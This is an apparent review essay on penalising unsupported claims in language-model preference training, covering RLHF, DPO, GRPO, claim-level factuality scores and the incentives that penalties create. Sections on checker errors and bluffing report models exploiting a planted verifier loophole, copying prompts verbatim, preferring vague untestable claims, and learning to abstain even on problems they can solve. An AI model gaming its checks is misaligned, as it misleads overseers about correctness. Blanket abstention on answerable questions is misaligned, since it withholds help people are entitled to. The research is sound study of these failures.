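# Penalising unsupported claims in preference-based training of language models: methods, limits and evidence

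## Preference training and unsupported claims: the background

In preference-based training, developers adjust a language model towards answers that people prefer. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large body of documents, which makes it fluent but a poor assistant. Preference training makes it much more useful but does not directly teach it which statements are true. Language models often produce detailed, confident text in which some claims are false or unsupported, an error that researchers call hallucination. If the people who compare answers like such text, training on their choices can make the model produce more of it.

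Researchers and developers have tried to reduce unsupported claims by penalising them during training. The effect is hard to predict because a model's count of unsupported claims can fall for several reasons. The model may become more accurate, but it may also write less, make vaguer statements, or learn phrasing that an automatic checker accepts even when the claims are unsupported.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

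The standard form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into an instruction-following model, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each prompt in a new set, and contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but each comparison records only which answer the contractor preferred, not why.

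The comparisons train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ with scores r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt would not change them, and no particular score means "accurate". An answer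 with a false sentence can still score well if labellers liked the rest or missed the error. Scores also depend on the instructions given to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when collecting training data, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy π does not simply chase the score. Training maximises

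average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from it. This second term is the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective also has an exact solution:

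π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training reweights the answers that the starting model could already give. A small β lets the reward dominate, and a large β keeps the policy close to the starting model.

RLHF does not necessarily make hallucination worse. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and preferences, and GPT-3 on neither, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The result is also weak evidence about long answers written from memory.

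### Training without a reward model, and training on groups

The experiments on factuality mostly use two later methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution above so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a preference pair, with y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the other:

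loss = −log σ( β log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO normally uses a fixed collection of pairs, with no new answers written during training. The loss does not depend on who picked the better answer, so a fact-checking program can pick it as easily as a person can. This made DPO attractive for work on hallucination.

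Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an online method, meaning that the current policy keeps writing new answers and training continues on those. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning by the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces it with an average. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and each answer i gets the advantage

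Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a KL penalty again limits drift. If four answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

In the basic version of this formula, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so a false claim in a good answer is encouraged as much as the true claims around it. The formula also divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78 lead to the same advantages as the more widely spread set above, yet a gap that small may be only noise if the rewards come from an imperfect checker. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a proposal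 to drop the division, though this weakens learning from hard questions that the policy rarely gets right. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, also corrects a bias that, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, can favour longer responses.

### What counts as a hallucination

A claim that contradicts its source text is usually called an intrinsic hallucination, and a claim that the source neither supports nor refutes is called an extrinsic hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of summarising a news article which reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If the summary states that the agency rejected the vaccine, the hallucination is intrinsic. If it adds that China has started testing a Covid-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, the hallucination is extrinsic.

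Information that a summary adds to its source may be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination for summaries. It counted any passage that the source document did not support as a hallucination, even a correct one. For example, one system put the year 2016 into a summary about a London mayoral election, which was correct but never mentioned in the article. Journalists also add facts like this in the opening line of a story. But when annotators examined one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information missing from the source, were wrong. Lack of support was a good warning sign of falsehood in those systems, though not proof of it.

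The definition gets harder when a user asks a question without supplying a source. Support then has to come from outside evidence, and researchers disagree about which evidence should count. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer with the model's training data and the user's input. By this standard, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. A model that answers "Paris" after reading a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars is hallucinating, although Paris is correct. *HalluLens* uses the word "factuality" only for agreement with the actual world.

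Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, suggest that every study should name the reference it checks claims against and judge each claim true, false or unknown. They count only the false claims as hallucinations. Their complaint about looser usage seems fair, because a reader told that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" cannot tell what fell without knowing the reference.

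Work on training mostly needs a broader definition of hallucination, because the available checkers can test whether evidence supports a claim but not whether the claim is true. Under this definition, a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the relevant evidence. An unsupported claim is one that the chosen evidence does not back, and it may still be true.

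### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes good claims with bad ones, so a single verdict of "true" or "false" is of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with this by splitting the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and that someone can check separately. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into claims, and others compared every relevant claim with English Wikipedia. The score is the share that Wikipedia supported:

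factual precision = supported claims / all claims

ChatGPT, then a new product, scored 58%. About 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so Min and colleagues judged individual claims rather than whole sentences. Precision was lower for obscure people and for claims late in a biography. They also built an automated version that uses retrieval software to find relevant passages and a language model to check each claim against them. This made it practical to use the score in training.

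FActScore makes some strong simplifications. It gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name. It excludes answers in which the model declined to respond. It also measures only precision, so it does not penalise omissions. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the approach beyond biographies. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone (replacing "he" with a name, for example), discards claims it classifies as irrelevant, and searches Google for evidence. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE still extracted almost everything, including "3.2 is a number". Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute, and skips advice,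 opinion and fiction. It processes each sentence together with its neighbours, so it doesn't need to rewrite claims. In their comparison, human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

VeriScore also shows that "unsupported" claims are not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted only nine. For the other 135, about 42%, the evidence was inconclusive, sometimes because the claim was too general and sometimes because no search result connected its parts. VeriScore merges the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. Training against this label would therefore mostly penalise claims that nobody has shown to be wrong.

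To make up for the weakness of precision alone, SAFE and VeriScore add a measure of how much an answer contains. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, with a ceiling of 1. The combined score, called F1@K, is

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it is zero for an answer with no supported claims. Somebody has to choose K. VeriScore sets it at the median number of claims that models produce for the kind of task in question, whereas *FactAlign* (2024), a study of training for long-form factuality, reports results with K at 100.

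### Ten claims or two

One answer to a question (A) might make ten claims, eight of which the evidence supports, while another (B) makes two claims, both supported.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 2 |
| Supported claims (detail level) | 8 | 2 |
| Factual precision | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.2 | 0 |
| F1@K with K = 10 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| F1@K with K = 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

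B has higher precision, but a reader who needed one of the other supported claims in A would be worse off with B. The combined score, F1@K, ranks A higher if K is 10 and B higher if K is 2. Whoever chooses K therefore has to judge how much detail is worth.

Suppose precision is the reward and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. By the exact solution for RLHF, ideal training makes B more likely than A by a factor of exp(0.2/β), which is about 1.2 when β is 1 and more than 7 when β is 0.1. A corrected version of A that keeps the eight supported claims and drops the other two is plainly the best of the three answers, but its precision is 1.0, the same as B's, so the reward does not favour it over B. B is also much easier to produce. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, make the same point by comparing a single correct fact with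 an answer containing fifty. Both can have perfect precision, but the single fact is far easier to get right. They measure detail by the number of supported claims rather than by length, since a policy can lengthen an answer with false claims.

The table leaves out information needed to judge whether A or B serves the reader better. The two unsupported claims in A might be harmless and even true, or one might state a dangerous dose. The six supported claims missing from B might be padding, or they might include a warning the reader needed.

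### When the stakes are high

A use of a language model is high-stakes when errors are harmful and the reader often cannot spot them. Errors are less serious when only one of these conditions holds. A programmer who runs faulty code usually finds out soon, and a wrong date in a pub quiz does no harm.

Medical records meet both conditions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 discharge notes drafted by a model. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. A doctor who sees the patient a month later has only the record to rely on. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing by hand often left out the same items, which suggests that most were minor. Omissions in general may be harder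 to catch than inventions. A careful reader might question an unsupported claim on the page, but to catch an omission, as the review *For the record* notes, the clinician has to recognise what is absent. This counts against answer B as well as answer A.

### Three families of remedy

The most direct remedy is to include factuality in the reward. A developer can add a term for factual precision, or limit unsupported claims and maximise ordinary quality within that limit. The exact rule determines which unsupported claims are penalised. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if their checker finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, answer A earns 0 if the documents contradict either of its two unsupported claims. If the documents do not address either claim, A earns 1, the same as B.

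Another family of methods keeps the training algorithm and changes the preference data. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them automatically for truthfulness, and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. If the score is factual precision, B becomes the preferred answer and A the rejected one, so any bias towards short answers enters through the data. Tian and colleagues automated the scoring because human checking is slow. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one biography.

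In the remaining family of methods, people still judge the answers, but they mark the particular sentences or claims that are wrong instead of choosing between whole answers. Training can then penalise only those passages. For answer A, this would mean penalising two claims and not the other eight, a distinction that can't be made with a single reward for the whole answer or with a preference pair. The obstacle is cost, which came to about $4 per biography when Min and colleagues paid freelancers to label biographies claim by claim.

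## What theory predicts when false claims are penalised

A penalty for false claims changes which guesses are worth making. In the simplest scheme a true claim earns 1 point, silence earns 0, and a false claim costs λ points. If a claim is true with probability p, stating it earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average. This beats silence only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Without a penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of 1, a guess is worth making only when confidence exceeds 50%. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

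### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this arithmetic to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer, because an abstention always scores 0 while some answer has a positive chance of scoring 1. The proof assumes that grades are strictly right or wrong, that abstentions always score 0, and that the test-taker knows this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

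The result is about tests rather than training algorithms, but it matters for training because developers choose their data, methods and models partly by test scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them, got more than three-quarters wrong, and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

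Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty for a wrong answer is small and abstain when it is large. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, so no single value of λ suits both. A penalty that appears only in the training reward is absent from the model's input when it answers a user, so training against it would tend to produce one general level of caution.

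The threshold also depends on the model having a usable estimate of p. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, are often well calibrated, meaning that among claims they rate at 70%, about 70% are true. Reinforcement learning can weaken this calibration.

### Why there are doubtful claims to penalise

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a base model produces false claims at all. They compare writing a valid answer with the easier task of classifying answers as valid or not. The classifier sees an even mix of valid texts and random errors, and labels a text valid if the language model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate then satisfies

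error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures one form of miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If a birthday never appeared in the training data, no classifier can pick it out, and a calibrated model has to make errors.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem assumes error-free training data, correct answers that follow no pattern, and one fixed way of writing each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher with real data.

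A penalty can stop a model from stating a birthday it has not learned, but it cannot supply the correct date. The lower bound applies only to calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theory therefore does not imply that hallucination is inevitable after further training. It does suggest that much of any improvement will come from the model leaving claims out, unless training also helps it use information it has already learned.

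### How the reward adds up the claims

Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they accept that degrees of error would be more natural. A developer has to decide how to combine a long answer's claims into one reward, and this choice changes the threshold.

The simplest choice is to add up the points for each claim. The threshold λ/(1 + λ) then applies to every claim separately, so a doubtful claim does not make a confident one less worthwhile. But the sum has no ceiling, so a model can increase its reward by padding its answer with trivial facts that nobody asked for, as long as each is above the threshold.

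Rewarding factual precision removes that incentive and creates the opposite one. If an answer has n claims, of which S are supported, adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected precision from S/n to (S + p)/(n + 1). This is an increase only if p > S/n, so the new claim must be more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. In an answer with 90% precision, adding a claim with an 85% chance of being supported lowers the expected reward. By the same argument, an answer maximises expected precision by including only the claim most likely to be supported.

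F1@K combines precision with a target of K supported claims. While S is below K, it equals 2S/(n + K), so a further claim raises the expected score whenever p is greater than half the current score. An answer that scores 0.8 would gain, on average, from a claim with only a 41% chance of support, which means F1@K protects detail partly by rewarding guesses. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall stops rising and the rule for precision applies.

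A binary reward is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 otherwise. Every uncertain claim lowers the chance of earning a 1, and an answer with no claims always earns it.

The differences are easy to see for a model that could make five relevant claims, with confidences of 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%:

| Reward | A further claim pays if its confidence exceeds | Claims in the best answer |
|---|---|---|
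| Sum, λ = 1 | 50% | 4 |
| Sum, λ = 3 | 75% | 3 |
| Precision | the answer's current precision | 1 |
| F1@K, K = 5 | half the current score | 4 |
| Binary | no uncertain claim pays | 0 |

These are the best answers if training maximises only the reward. In practice, the KL penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting model, which rarely writes answers with one claim or none.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

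The exact solution for RLHF, in which training multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), takes only a few lines to derive. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. Let π* be the distribution π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms gives log π₀ = log π* − r/β + log Z. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π*) + (average reward)/β − log Z

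and therefore

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training maximises the left side. On the right, β log Z does not depend on the policy, and KL(π ‖ π*) is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum. The derivation requires a positive β, a reward with an upper limit, and a policy that can represent any distribution. Real neural networks do not meet the last condition.

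With a binary reward, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. If one error-free answer was three times as likely as another before training, it is still three times as likely afterwards. The ICML 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Chen and colleagues, presents as a theoretical result that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free answers. A precision reward lacks this property when answers contain mistakes, because it also ranks imperfect answers against each other, and a policy can raise its reward by changing its style.

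If the starting model gives an error-free answer with probability A, the optimum does so with probability

A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

To reach 90%, β must be about 0.23 if A is 10% and about 0.45 if A is 50%. Dymetman therefore argues that developers should set the target rate directly, since the same β leads to different rates in different models. Factuality experiments can use far smaller values, such as the 0.001 and 0.003 that Chen and colleagues used for two models. At 0.001, the ideal optimum multiplies the odds of an error-free answer by exp(1000), a number with over 400 digits. Their runs typically lasted about 2,000 steps and almost certainly ended far from that optimum, so the length of training may have limited the change more than β did.

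### Error-free answers are mostly short

Training that keeps only error-free answers tends to make a model's answers less detailed, even if it preserves the relative odds of those answers exactly. Suppose each claim is right with probability 0.9 and errors are independent. An answer with 5 claims is then error-free 59% of the time, and an answer with 30 claims only 4% of the time. If the starting model writes these short and long answers equally often, about 93% of its error-free answers are short, so only about 7% of the trained model's answers would be long.

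The size of this effect depends heavily on how much the model knows:

| Chance that each claim is right | 5 claims, error-free | 30 claims, error-free | Short answers after training, from an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 56% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | 93% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.002% | over 99.9% |

The model would lose little detail on a well-known subject and become very brief on an obscure one. Some of this brevity is desirable, because thirty claims about an obscure scientist are of little use to a reader if nine are invented. But the selection acts on whole answers, so an answer with 29 true claims and one small error is penalised as heavily as one full of inventions.

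At moderate values of β, a precision reward penalises errors less than the binary reward does, because a long answer with 27 correct claims out of 30 still earns 0.9. Starting from the same even mix, with each claim 90% likely to be right, the optimal policy for a precision reward at β = 0.1 gives about 60% short answers. At β = 0.01 the share of short answers is about 93%, the same as for the binary reward, because almost all the remaining answers are fully correct.

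Independence is a strong assumption, because errors in real answers tend to cluster. A model that has confused two people, for example, will get many details wrong together. For a given average accuracy, clustering leaves more long answers free of errors, which weakens the bias. The calculation also compares only two fixed lengths, while a real model could learn to drop its least certain claims and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues found that the number of correct claims in biographies hardly changed, which suggests that something like this happened.

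Dymetman gives a separate reason to doubt that training will preserve the distribution of error-free answers. A network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to repeat one safe answer. When β is small, any gain in the error-free rate outweighs the loss of variety. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols. The checker accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match. The model's third symbol can depend only on the second, so it cannot copy the starting model's spread over the nine valid sequences. At β = 0.1, the trained model gave one sequence 97% of the time. Dymetman presents this collapse as a qualitative prediction for language models, not a theorem. In factual writing, the equivalent would be a stock answer that is always safe, such as a biography that gives only a name and a profession.

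Some developers drop the KL penalty, which removes even the guarantee that holds in the ideal case. Without the penalty (β = 0), a policy that repeats one correct answer earns the same reward as one that keeps the full variety of correct answers.

### A fixed penalty or a cap

A developer who subtracts a fixed λ for each unsupported claim chooses the price of an error and discovers the error rate afterwards. With a constraint it is the other way round. The developer maximises ordinary quality subject to

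average unsupported rate ≤ d

and lets the price adjust. The standard method uses the Lagrangian

average quality − λ · (average unsupported rate − d)

and after each batch updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured unsupported rate − d))

where η is a step size. The penalty grows while the model exceeds the cap and shrinks once it is below. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about shortening a model's reasoning, shows how closely the approaches are related: a fixed penalty is the same objective with the multiplier frozen.

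A cap on the overall rate of unsupported claims does not set a minimum confidence for each claim. In the example with five possible claims, a cap of 20% admits the first four because their average confidence is 81%. These include the 60% claim, which a fixed penalty of 3 would exclude, because the other three raise the average enough. Similarly, a cap of 10% allows one invented claim if the answer also contains nine trivial true ones.

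*The Weakest Link* (2026) makes this objection to averages in general, in work on training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. If the average penalty over T steps may not exceed d, a single step can have a penalty as high as T · d when the others have none. The paper proposes limiting the average over the first k steps, for every k, so the penalty at step k can be at most k · d. If each unsupported claim has a penalty of 1 and d is 5%, none of the first 19 claims can be unsupported. Being stricter about early steps makes sense for reasoning, where an early mistake spoils the later steps, but is less obviously right for a medical summary, where the dangerous claim may come last.

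It is uncertain whether a cap on unsupported claims, enforced by an adjustable multiplier, would reduce hallucination in long answers, because none of the works discussed here trains a model under one. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of cap to limit harmful content while maximising helpfulness, and tests it on Pythia-70m, a very small model. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the probability of hallucination, but only when the model generates text, not during training.

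If the model doesn't know enough to meet the cap, the multiplier keeps rising until the model says almost nothing, which is one reason to limit the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* does. The measured rate also includes the checker's mistakes, so if the checker rejects 8% of true claims, even entirely true answers can't meet a 5% cap. Nor does a cap prevent the model from taking shortcuts to meet it. When the developers in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) penalised unsupported content, their model began to copy the prompt word for word.

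### When the checker is wrong

All the thresholds above depend on the probability that the checker accepts a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A claim that is true with probability p is then accepted with probability 0.1 + 0.7p. With λ = 1, the confidence needed to make a claim rises from 50% to 57%. With λ = 3, it rises from 75% to 93%. With λ = 9, the chance of acceptance must be at least 90%, but even a claim that is certainly true has only an 80% chance, so the model always does better by making no claim. A heavy penalty therefore needs a checker that rarely rejects true claims. Otherwise it favours well-documented facts over obscure ones, regardless of what the model knows.

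Accepting false claims creates a different problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, examine when training against an automatic checker raises the measured reward while correctness falls. Write a for the share of answers that the checker accepts and h for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers make up a(1 − h) of the total. If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while h rises from 20% to 35%, correct answers fall from 48% to 45.5%, and the developer sees only the improvement in acceptance. In general, correctness falls when

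a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a)

At the ideal KL optimum this could not happen with a binary reward and a checker that accepts every correct answer. The optimum multiplies all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor, so the mix of right and wrong among them stays the same and correct answers become more common. The trouble arises because a network's answers share parameters, and an update that makes one answer likelier also changes others. Moya and colleagues show that h grows exactly when

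(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, respectively. The first term can have either sign, and is positive if the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones, such as a confident and specific style, are even stronger in accepted errors. The second term is never negative, because accepted errors also earn reward, and their effect on the update grows with their number.

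These results assume gradient flow, an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They also assume a fixed checker that gives a yes-or-no verdict and never rejects a correct answer. Fact-checkers break this last assumption, since they often find no evidence for true claims. Moya and colleagues note that training then also suppresses correct answers that the checker rejects, which is another reason total correctness can fall.

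A developer cannot find the accepted errors by studying the training logs. Moya and colleagues prove that the logs have the same distribution whether all accepted answers are right or some are wrong, because the true labels never enter the training. No adjustment based on those logs alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. Developers can instead audit some accepted answers against the truth and add a correction that makes the errors found less likely. The guarantee for this correction requires audits that cover every kind of accepted error the model produces, probabilities that change smoothly, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward.

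Their language-model experiment used an artificial task in which Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter of them were. The researchers built in the loophole and fine-tuned the model to use it some of the time before GRPO began, so the 2.2% is not an estimate of how often a model would be correct in factual writing. In simpler simulations, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness rose when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. This is a reason to measure how often a checker accepts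 the model's own wrong answers, both before and during training.

### When training teaches bluffing

A checker can also fail by leaving some statements unchecked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a scheme that gives a reward of b for an answer the checker cannot test, and r for a testable answer that passes. For example, a model judging a computer program can answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can confirm, or "buggy" with an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" always earns b. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, honesty earns more on average when pr > b.

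GRPO updates do not follow this comparison exactly, because "correct" is also the right verdict on sound programs, and training on those makes it more common everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the condition

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

for a training step to make the model more honest in expectation. Here p̃ is the success rate on the items where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the items on which the untestable verdict is right. They assume that advantages are centred on the group average without division by the standard deviation, that samples in a group are independent, and that each answer comes down to a choice between two verdicts. They also keep only first-order effects of a step and replace the interactions between individual items by averages. The proposition gives the direction of one step, not the end point of training, since p̃ and κ both change along the way.

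If the untestable answer is "I don't know", the condition pr/b > 1 has the same form as the confidence threshold. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −λ. Adding λ to every score gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ, so the condition becomes p > λ/(1 + λ). Here, though, p is the model's average success rate, not its confidence on one question. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on grade-school mathematics with a small model that got 70% of its answers right, which puts the critical penalty at about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of nearly 3, somewhat above the prediction, but stopped almost entirely at about 9.

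That collapse matters for any plan to set λ according to the harm an error would cause. The simple threshold implies that a model facing a penalty of 9 should still answer questions it is at least 90% sure of. Instead, the model learned during training to abstain in general, including on problems it could solve.

The model's success rate can improve during training, so a run that starts slightly below the threshold can recover. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the runs with a checker stayed honest or recovered, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. The best schedule was to reward honest attempts generously at first and cut the reward once the model had improved. For factuality, the analogous schedule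 would start with a mild penalty and increase it later, though their tests of the schedule used logic puzzles. Rewarding honesty too heavily also backfired, because models given large rewards for finding bugs began to call about half of the sound programs buggy.

In long-form writing, a vague claim is the closest thing to an untestable verdict. A reward that penalises only contradictions, as Binary RAR does, gives 1 to a statement too vague to contradict, but gives 1 to a specific statement only if no contradiction is found. In the notation above, b and r are both 1, so pr/b equals p, and the vague statement has the advantage whenever the specific one is uncertain. This applies Bottman and Oblomkov's condition beyond the settings they tested, and the condition has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its usual style. That penalty may matter a good deal, since Chen and colleagues' model drifted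 into short, uninformative answers when they set its weight β too low.

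## Human feedback: what raters miss and what detailed corrections add

Human raters, like automatic checkers, accept some false claims and reject some true ones. In ordinary RLHF, they also have to combine accuracy, relevance, tone and completeness into a single judgment.

### How much factual errors count

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different errors lower a text's overall rating. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, and a separate group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual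 errors and misstatements of what the user had supplied lowered it much less. A model trained on such ratings would often do better to guess than to decline, the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks.

The regression may understate how much raters care about facts. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals), and noise in the error labels shrinks the estimated effect of an error on the overall rating. The people who gave the overall ratings may also have missed many of the errors. The data don't show whether they missed errors or noticed them and didn't care, but a reward model trained on their ratings would undervalue accuracy in either case.

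Asking raters directly about factual errors doesn't solve the problem, because their general impression of an answer affects how factual they judge it to be. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were off-topic but no more likely to be false. Raters still marked them as less factual, even though the instructions asked them to judge factuality in absolute terms.

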